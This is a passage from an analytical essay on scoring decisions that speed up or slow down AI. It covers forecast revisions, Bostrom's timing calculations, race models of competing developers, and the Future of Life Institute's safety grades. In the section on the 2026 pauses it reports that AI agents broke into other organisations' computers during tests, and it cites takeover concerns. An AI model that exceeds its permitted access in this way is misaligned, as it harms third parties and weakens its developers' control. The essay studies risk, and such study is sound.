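| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

The median moved later by half a year within two months, then later by another ten months, and then earlier by almost a year in the three months up to October 2026. The largest estimate of ChatGPT's effect is 16 weeks. An effect of that size could be real and still not show up in this series, because ordinary revisions are several times larger.

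The range around the median is wide too. In August 2025 the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from January 2026 to June 2030. By October 2026 it ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates that had already passed. Either some forecasters thought an existing system already qualified, or many had not updated their answers. In both cases a change in the median mixes news about AI with disagreement over what counts. A stricter Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", had a median of November 2030 in October 2026, nearly two years earlier than its median in July.

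An individual forecaster is no more precise. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano put the probability at 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040, a rise of about 0.2 points a month. If ChatGPT had moved the whole curve forward by four weeks, his probability for 2035 should have gone up by 0.2 points. If it had moved the curve by 16 weeks, as his critic claimed, the increase should have been 0.8 points. Nobody states such probabilities to within a point. Christiano's view has since moved much further than that. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by autumn 2026 Christiano thought a takeover by AI systems was possible within 6 to 12 months.

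Some of the movement in forecasts may also be error. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He says figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI show it completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a decision can change the forecast by affecting benchmark scores while doing little to the actual arrival date.

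### Two models of progress

So the size of the shift is uncertain by a factor of several, even for a single product. For scoring decisions, though, it matters more whether an earlier arrival makes the final outcome worse. The commenter who estimated 3 to 7 years used two deliberately extreme models to examine this.

In the compute-limited model, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime. OpenAI could not change that date, so scaling up language models early only gave the world an earlier look at the kind of system that was coming and gave researchers something to study. The commenter thinks OpenAI's capabilities work was strictly good if this model is right.

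In the insight-limited model, the price of computing power doesn't matter, and progress depends on a sequence of discoveries, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or RLHF. Each discovery that OpenAI made early brought all the later ones forward, including the last. Under this model, OpenAI's work was almost entirely harmful, apart from any other good it did, because it took away years in which people could have prepared. The commenter wouldn't credit OpenAI with alerting the world either, since somebody would have built such a system anyway. The commenter acknowledges that both models are false but thought the insight-limited one was closer to the truth.

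A reply in the same thread questioned how useful the lost years would have been. Before language models, people working on alignment often imagined AGI as something like a very literal computer program pursuing a goal. Language models behave quite differently, so much of that earlier work may have been a dead end. If so, the time that matters runs from when useful work becomes possible to when AGI arrives. The commenter accepted this and called the interval preparation time.

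Suppose a decision brings language models forward by s years and AGI forward by a years. Preparation time that starts with language models changes by s − a. If researchers could do useful work all along, it changes by −a. With s equal to four years, the two models and the two views of early work give four answers:

| | Useful work was possible all along | Useful work starts with language models |
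|---|---|---|
| Compute-limited (a = 0) | No change | 4 years gained |
| Insight-limited (a = 4) | 4 years lost | No change |

Depending on the cell, the same decision gains four years, loses four years or has no effect, even if everyone using the table agrees on when ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI. The commenter guessed that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, largely because they are impressive enough to drive its development. That guess is close to the bottom right-hand cell, provided the reply is right about the earlier research.

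Christiano has defended a position between the two columns. He expects most effective safety work to come when people can study systems much closer to being dangerous. He also thinks delay is useful because the AI safety community has been growing independently of public interest in AI, and a later arrival gives it longer to grow. Even if little could have been done in 2018, a researcher who enters the field in 2030 can't help if AGI arrives in 2028.

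### Spending early to avoid a jump

People at OpenAI also used to defend its pace by arguing that going faster early uses up overhang, or unused room for rapid progress. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, whoever eventually builds AGI can scale it up suddenly, and society has little time to react.

Christiano applied this to spending. He would rather live in a world where the training run that produces transformative AI costs $10 billion than one where it costs $1 billion. If, for illustration, the most anyone could spend on a run were $100 billion, a developer could still increase spending tenfold in the first world and a hundredfold in the second. He thought effects like this would cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down by not developing RLHF.

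He judged that the effect was real for OpenAI's early work, and larger than everything the safety community would have achieved directly with a few more years. But he thought the argument failed to justify OpenAI's pace, because the harms of that pace were larger still, above all the lost time for the community to grow. He suspected that motivated reasoning had made the argument popular inside the company.

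Conjecture objects that using up an overhang is the same activity as advancing capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step. For a few years only a small group of hobbyists knew about it. Once it became widely known, AI companies started training models to reason that way, and the models became considerably more capable. On this account, the overhang had been delaying progress until people publicised the method.

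Both arguments depend on how fast an overhang closes once people notice it, which is unknown. Leaving it in place sets up a sudden jump in capabilities later if it closes within months, but slows progress if most developers overlook it for years.

### Bostrom's calculation

Even if everyone agreed on how much a delay lowers the risk, they would still have to decide how much harm the delay does. Christiano noted that about 1 percent of people die every year, and guessed that bringing AI forward by a year lowers the chance of survival by less than 1 percent. Someone who cares only about people alive today might therefore not mind the acceleration. Another commenter was astonished by the comparison because extinction, unlike the death of 1 percent of people, leaves no one with a future.

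*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to develop superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was among the first to make the risk from superintelligence widely known, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

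Of course, a launch could also wait until it is safer. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards. Let p₀ be today's risk of catastrophe, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after a delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

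| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting is pointless if safety improves very slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it improves very fast.

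When any delay is worthwhile, the risk remaining at the best time to launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which does not depend on p₀. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the remaining risk is 18.6 percent. Someone using this formula would launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone, because waiting another year would lose more life-years than it saved.

The best arrival time also depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance a year of ending it (an invented figure). The best time for transformative AI to arrive is then when the remaining risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + r), or about 0.9 percent. Starting from 20 percent, with the same 10 percent yearly improvement, the wait is about 29 years instead of 8 months. If transformative AI were due in five years, a decision that delayed it by one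 more year would score as negative on the first calculation and positive on the second, though both make the same assumptions about how safety work progresses.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the first calculation settles the matter. In his forum introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse timing from the point of view of reducing existential risk, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done". In the comments he says he wouldn't argue that the view he analysed is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still objects to the paper and calls the acceleration he thinks it argues for "abhorrent". An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighed the risk of launching against humanity's other risks, and Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble of a few percent came out as rational. Accepting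 some risk can therefore be rational without a narrow concern for people alive today, but that concern greatly raises the acceptable amount.

### When the delay comes

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its precursors. Once developers have a nearly ready system, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with safety work, so he expects weeks to months of rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and slower gains after that.

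Under these assumptions, it is often best to pause for months or a few years after the system exists. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to build the system sooner than would happen by default. He calls this combination "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his view, three months of delay can be harmful in 2018 but valuable just before launch. A timeline shift measured only in months does not capture this difference.

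He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It may come too early, turn up nothing and make people unwilling to pause again. Work may move to less careful countries, or to military projects if those are exempt. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, creating an overhang. He is most comfortable with a company using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because this kind of pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is only a few months long.

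### The pauses of 2026

Two frontier developers paused some of their training in 2026 after AI agents from both broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, saying it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

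On 12 September Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman said he agreed. Amodei's call for "an extra year or two" went well beyond what Anthropic or OpenAI had done.

These events are decent evidence that the developers now think some delay is worthwhile at this stage. They are weaker evidence that the developers think later is better in general, because the companies were responding to security failures, and a company can stop one kind of training for two weeks without delaying its next model. Clark (2026), a summary of Bostrom's paper in *Import AI 445* by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes the more general view that slowing down may make sense near the end but is risky.

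A pause of a few weeks would be too small to see in a forecast. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved 355 days earlier between late July and late October, a period that covers all of these pauses. If the pauses had caused a six-week delay, the median would have moved 397 days earlier without them, and nobody could have told the difference. Someone who scored the pauses by the change in the forecast would conclude that they had sped AI up by almost a year. Zvi notes that pacing or pausing would lengthen timelines, but the forecasters he was covering were mostly shortening theirs, many in response to a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

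Amodei's slowdown of a year or two would be about as large as the biggest recent swing in the median forecast, or larger. If the industry slowed down by that much, the forecast might well show it, but a forecaster would still need to separate the effect of the slowdown from everything else that happened in the same period.

### The four tests

Two well-informed people who agreed on the dollar amount differed by a factor of four to eight on the number of weeks, because one of them used a multiplier that he admitted was a guess. Measuring the pace of progress directly is more promising. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved over time and has proposed it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If every frontier developer published such a curve, outsiders could see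 a slowdown of months, and perhaps a shorter one. They would still need a way to estimate from the curve when transformative AI will arrive.

*Attribution* is harder because many decisions can each have a large effect, and their shares of credit need not sum to 100 percent. Nobody can therefore work out what one decision did by subtracting the others from the total. In the argument over ChatGPT, Christiano first objected that if ChatGPT and every other important event each got credit for $10 billion, the credits would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later corrected himself, because the typical variation from independent effects of equal size grows with the square root of their number. A hundred independent events of $10 billion each produce a typical variation of $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion.

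Asking forecasters what would happen under each choice may not reveal the effect of the choice itself, because a conditional forecast isn't a causal one, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. A company is more likely to pause when its models have become alarmingly capable, so a good forecaster who hears that there will be a pause may expect AGI sooner, even if the pause itself delays it. The essay also reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when researchers tested them about a year earlier.

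The measure does worst on the test of direction. To call a delay good or bad, a scorer has to decide whether compute or insight is the main limit on progress, judge how much of the work done before capable models was useful, guess how quickly overhangs close, and choose whether the aim is to save people alive now or to prevent human extinction. The sign is best supported for a delay just before launch, which is beneficial in many cases under both Bostrom's calculation for people alive today and the calculation for humanity's survival. For a decision made in 2017, reasonable answers to these questions can make a delay look either good or bad.

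The people who argued over how many weeks ChatGPT had sped up AI thought other effects mattered more. Christiano suggested that the more important effect was probably drawing more people into the field. The critic agreed that he was most worried about having more companies in the race, and thought Microsoft and Google would be less careful and harder to regulate than the AI companies that had led until then. Another commenter answered that large companies often like regulation because they can afford the costs and smaller competitors can't. Christiano also suspected that the speed-up was not the dominant part of OpenAI's overall effect, but he left open whether the rest was good or bad.

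## Is a smaller number of leading developers safer?

The critic who thought ChatGPT had brought AGI 8 to 16 weeks closer was more worried that it had brought more companies into the race. If he was right, the number of frontier developers may be a better measure of a decision than the timeline shift. OpenAI's founding in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021 each seem to have added one, but the total on a single day can be two or nine, depending on the method of counting. The effect of one more developer also depends heavily on how close it is to the others.

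### Counting developers

One way to count leading developers is by the computing power used to train their models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, treats a model as a frontier model if it was among the top five at its release by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Because the top five always has five places, this rule can't show whether the frontier is getting more crowded. Another way is to count the models above a fixed threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose systemic risks, and Epoch AI has identified 33 public models at or above that level. That number will keep growing as training runs get larger, so Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold. Both methods also count models rather than developers, and one company can train several.

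Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power each company has available. The five with the most in 2025–2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). According to the same page, developers with less computing power should also count if their models are globally competitive, as those of the leading Chinese companies are.

That requires a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and in the table that Epoch AI published in July 2026 OpenAI's best model led with 161.3 points. The number of frontier developers then depends on how far behind the leader a company may be:

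| Points behind the leader | Developers counted, at least | Who joins at this cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 7 | 4 | Google, Meta |
| 10 | 7 | Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot |
| 13 | 9 | DeepSeek, xAI |

Even with a fixed cutoff, the count can change between editions of the index. In this table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is 6.2 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In another edition, they are 2.7 points apart. A five-point cutoff would therefore exclude Google in one edition and include it in the other, even though neither company had released anything new.

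The gap between developers can also be measured in time. According to Epoch AI, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

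The widest count includes everyone trying to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes had no realistic chance of being first. But if any group that succeeds could cause a catastrophe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome, even if it is years behind. Someone worried about a single reckless builder should therefore use a wide count rather than the narrow one that suits concerns about companies cutting corners to win.

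### A concentration index

A count treats a company with 1 percent of the market like one with 60 percent. Economists who study competition often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index instead, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Four equal developers would score 2,500, and a monopoly would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score, here 3.3. Merging the two smallest developers would raise the index by 400, to 3,400, while merging the two largest would raise it by 2,400.

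For AI, the index depends heavily on what the shares measure. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Suppose these eight companies were the whole market and the six Chinese ones were equal in size. By revenue, the index would be above 4,000, and the Chinese companies would contribute about 14 points. Judging by this figure, Chinese developers would hardly matter, although four of the nine developers in the capability table are Chinese. Squaring the shares gives small companies almost no weight, which makes sense for studying prices but much less sense for studying accidents.

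### How long a lead lasts

Neither the count nor the index measures how far ahead the leader is. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

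These figures are for AI models, so a company replacing its own best model counts as a change of lead. They are still good evidence that no developer has been far ahead recently. The size of the lead matters because, in the best-known theoretical model of an AI race, it determines how careful the winner is.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so a team gives up speed in proportion to the safety it adds. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

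A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that capability matters much more than risk-taking.

The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

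| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | Lead over the second team / e |

In the last case, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It therefore won't try to overtake the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

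Take enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3. The leader's safety is 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. Now add one team:

- If it is 0.1 behind the leader, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.
- If it is behind the second team, nothing changes.
- If it is 0.5 ahead of the old leader, the new lead is 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent.

All three cases add one team, so the number of teams alone doesn't determine whether risk rises or falls. Even a newcomer that takes the lead can raise the risk. If it were 0.2 ahead of the old leader, the risk would rise to 80 percent, because its lead would be shorter than the old leader's had been.

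If nothing is known about a newcomer, it is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it. Suppose two teams are racing and a third joins, with its capability drawn from the same range as theirs, and that this range is narrow enough that no team would choose complete safety. The risk then rises with probability one half, stays the same with probability one third and falls with probability one sixth. With more teams already racing, a newcomer is more likely to make no difference, but it is still three times as likely to raise the risk as to lower it.

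The averages in the paper point the same way, with one exception. These are the risks its formulas give at an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The exception is the middle row at μ = 5, where five teams are safer than two. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners, and with more teams the best one is less likely to be weak.

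Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging mergers is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. The effect on risk depends on which teams merge. Suppose a third team is 0.8 behind the leader in the example above. If the top two teams merge and the result is as capable as the old leader, the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.8 and the risk falls from 70 to 20 percent. If the bottom two merge and are no more capable than the better of them, the risk stays at 70 percent. Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the risk is 40 percent.

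The model's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In 2013 the three researchers thought real teams were close to knowing nobody's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Public rankings now give every company a decent idea of where its rivals stand, so the case in which everyone's capability is known is probably the closest to today's race. It is unclear whether secrecy would help, though. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies approaching a safety threshold find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden.

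*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that a close race makes people careless. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants chose it partly because of what their opponent did and because they feared falling behind. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. Each race had only two participants, so the experiment can't show what effect a third would have.

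The race model also assumes that every team would cut corners to the same degree in the same position. It doesn't address whether real developers differ in their concern for safety, or whether anyone can measure that concern.

### The Chicago study

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. In this model, when more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, with a higher risk of catastrophe when it does.

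They also find that a company can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, reaching AGI has negative expected value for the companies, but they race anyway. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

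Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at this critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can lower the risk because they leave room for safety work, so restricting developers' access to chips could raise it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The researchers also see a case for a cautious public project, which could lead private companies to be more careful.

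Using this result to score a chip restriction requires knowing whether the number of leading developers is above or below the critical number. The critical number must depend on how valuable and how dangerous AGI is, and estimates of both vary enormously. The number of leading developers is also uncertain, as the capability table shows. If the critical number were five, a seven-point cutoff would put the industry below it and a ten-point cutoff would put it above.

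### How much would one fewer developer help?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same problem with illustrative numbers. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs divide their computing power between research and other uses. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

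| Labs and rule | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the competition so that three labs would race that hard. The row for three racing labs is therefore an input, and he describes all the figures as a scenario. The comparisons are more interesting than the individual risk levels. Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while putting all three under a common speed limit cuts it by 69. Even a limit that allows only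 a year's delay cuts the risk slightly more than removing a lab.

These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself add danger. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

The number of labs also affects what happens when one of them slows down alone. The Chicago researchers say that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, when there are two labs, the rival always responds to a small slowdown by slowing down. With three labs, the others do so only if the prize is more than three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. This supports having few developers, particularly for people who hope that one company's restraint will spread.

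Other work finds that competition can also make companies more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can produce a rush to deploy early, but that companies may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The rush is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because customers don't want unreliable products. But it also cites signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks, such as reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. So more competition may well make AI products safer in everyday use without lowering the chance of a catastrophe.

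### The case against concentration

Monopoly looks very good in Gan's model, which includes only the labs' own gains and losses. A single lab has no rival to beat and bears all of the danger it creates, so it would choose the same slow pace as three labs under the common rule. But much of the harm people fear from a single developer would fall on everyone else, and the model leaves that out.

The most serious fear is abuse of power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control, possibly "a world government dictatorship". A government that controlled the only advanced AI would have the same advantage, in addition to its army. Schmied thinks a small group seizing power might be worse than an AI takeover.

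Whether the danger of abuse of power outweighs the danger of racing depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that nobody would abuse the technology with three developers, and that a merger leaves two. On Gan's figures, the merger raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 47 percent, so it does net harm only if abuse of power then ruins more than about 47 percent of the futures that avoid catastrophe. If the merger instead lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, to use invented numbers, it would do net harm if abuse ruined more than about 2.2 percent of those futures. Someone who thinks racing is very likely to end in catastrophe should therefore accept much more concentration than someone who thinks it adds a couple of percentage points of risk.

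Concentration also removes independent checks. With several developers, one company's researchers can discover a flaw that the others have missed, a worried employee can leave for a competitor, and regulators can compare one company's claims with another's. If each developer had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw that all their systems shared, the chance that at least one noticed would be 75 percent with two developers and 94 percent with four. But having more developers also makes a reckless release more likely. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being reckless enough to release a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two developers and 34 percent with four. Noticing a flaw helps only if the other developers listen, while one reckless release may be enough for a catastrophe.

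Mergers within one country would also leave the international race in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that countries may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow them down if they think other countries aren't doing the same. Merging all the American developers might lengthen the American lead, which increases safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It might also alarm China into racing harder, which would count as greater enmity in that model.

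### Scoring a decision by the count

People can agree on the number of frontier developers much more easily than on a timeline shift, provided they first agree on the cutoff. Switching from the five-point cutoff one year to the ten-point cutoff the next can create a false trend.

Founding Anthropic clearly added a developer, but what would have happened otherwise is less clear. In the July table, Anthropic is 0.3 points behind OpenAI, and the next company, Google, is 6.2 points behind OpenAI. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's lead would be about twenty times as large, which in the race model would let it be far more careful. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, the lead might have been even larger, and if they had gone to Google, there might have been no lead at all. The 2017 grant didn't change the number of developers, because OpenAI already existed, but any help it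 gave OpenAI may have changed the gaps between them.

In most of the models, more developers raise the risk of an accident. This claim has better support than the general claim that later development is better, but the support comes mainly from theory, and the models assume that companies sacrifice safety to get ahead. Founding a company can still lower the risk if the newcomer takes a long lead or, as many founders have hoped, is more careful than its rivals.

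The main weakness of counting leading developers is that the count leaves out abuse of power, the loss of independent checks and how cautious each company is. It also leaves out people who don't develop models but download one that is about four months behind the best. If a model that anyone can download were capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it would matter little whether two companies or nine were at the frontier.

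## Can developers' concern for safety be measured?

A count of frontier developers and the race model both leave out differences in how careful companies are. If some are more careful than others, a decision that moves money or talent between companies could matter more than one that changes the number of companies. Outsiders can't see how much a company's leaders worry about catastrophe, but they can read what the company publishes, watch what it does and test the models it releases. Several organisations turn this evidence into grades.

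The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit, also published the 2023 pause letter. The index's summer edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The previous winter edition came out in December 2025, but at the start of December 2026 the institute's home page still listed the summer edition as the most recent.

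### How the index works

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence is public, including companies' policies, technical reports on new models, benchmark results and investigative journalism. The staff also email each company a survey about matters that companies rarely publish. Of its 35 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

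Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know well. In 2026 five of them were AI researchers at universities, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The others were Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The experts grade against fixed standards, so in principle every company could get an A. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator.

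The institute converts each letter grade to a number, from 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, and 3.3 for a B+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. These are the 2026 grades of the top three companies.

| Domain | Indicators | What the experts look at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ |
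| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published policies for handling severe risks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling very capable AI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary codes, public policy | B+ | B− | B− |

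All three do best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, the domain closest to the final outcome. Existential safety is only a sixth of the overall score, so a company can make up for a failing grade there by being open about its products. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from the other domains.

### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024*, in 2024, and summer and winter editions of the *AI Safety Index* in 2025. The overall scores below are out of a maximum of 4.3.

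| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
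| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Experts* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The method changed with each edition. OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 points in the seven months between the first two editions, but the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from changes at OpenAI. Only four experts, Russell, Revanur, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, sat on all four panels.

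Replacing one expert can change the scores even if no company changes. Suppose one of seven experts leaves and the replacement grades every company a full letter lower. If all seven grade every domain, every score falls by a seventh of a point, or 0.14. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the top three companies' scores moved by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points, which is too little to mean anything. OpenAI's letter grade still fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+.) Two findings are much more solid. The order of the top three has held for three editions, and their lead over every other company is large.

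No company scored above D on existential safety in either 2025 edition. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D, and the other six companies failed. This is slight progress at best, since Anthropic already had a D+ in 2024. The 2026 experts credited the top three companies for doing research and supporting outside researchers, but found that none of them had an explicit strategy for staying in control of much more capable systems.

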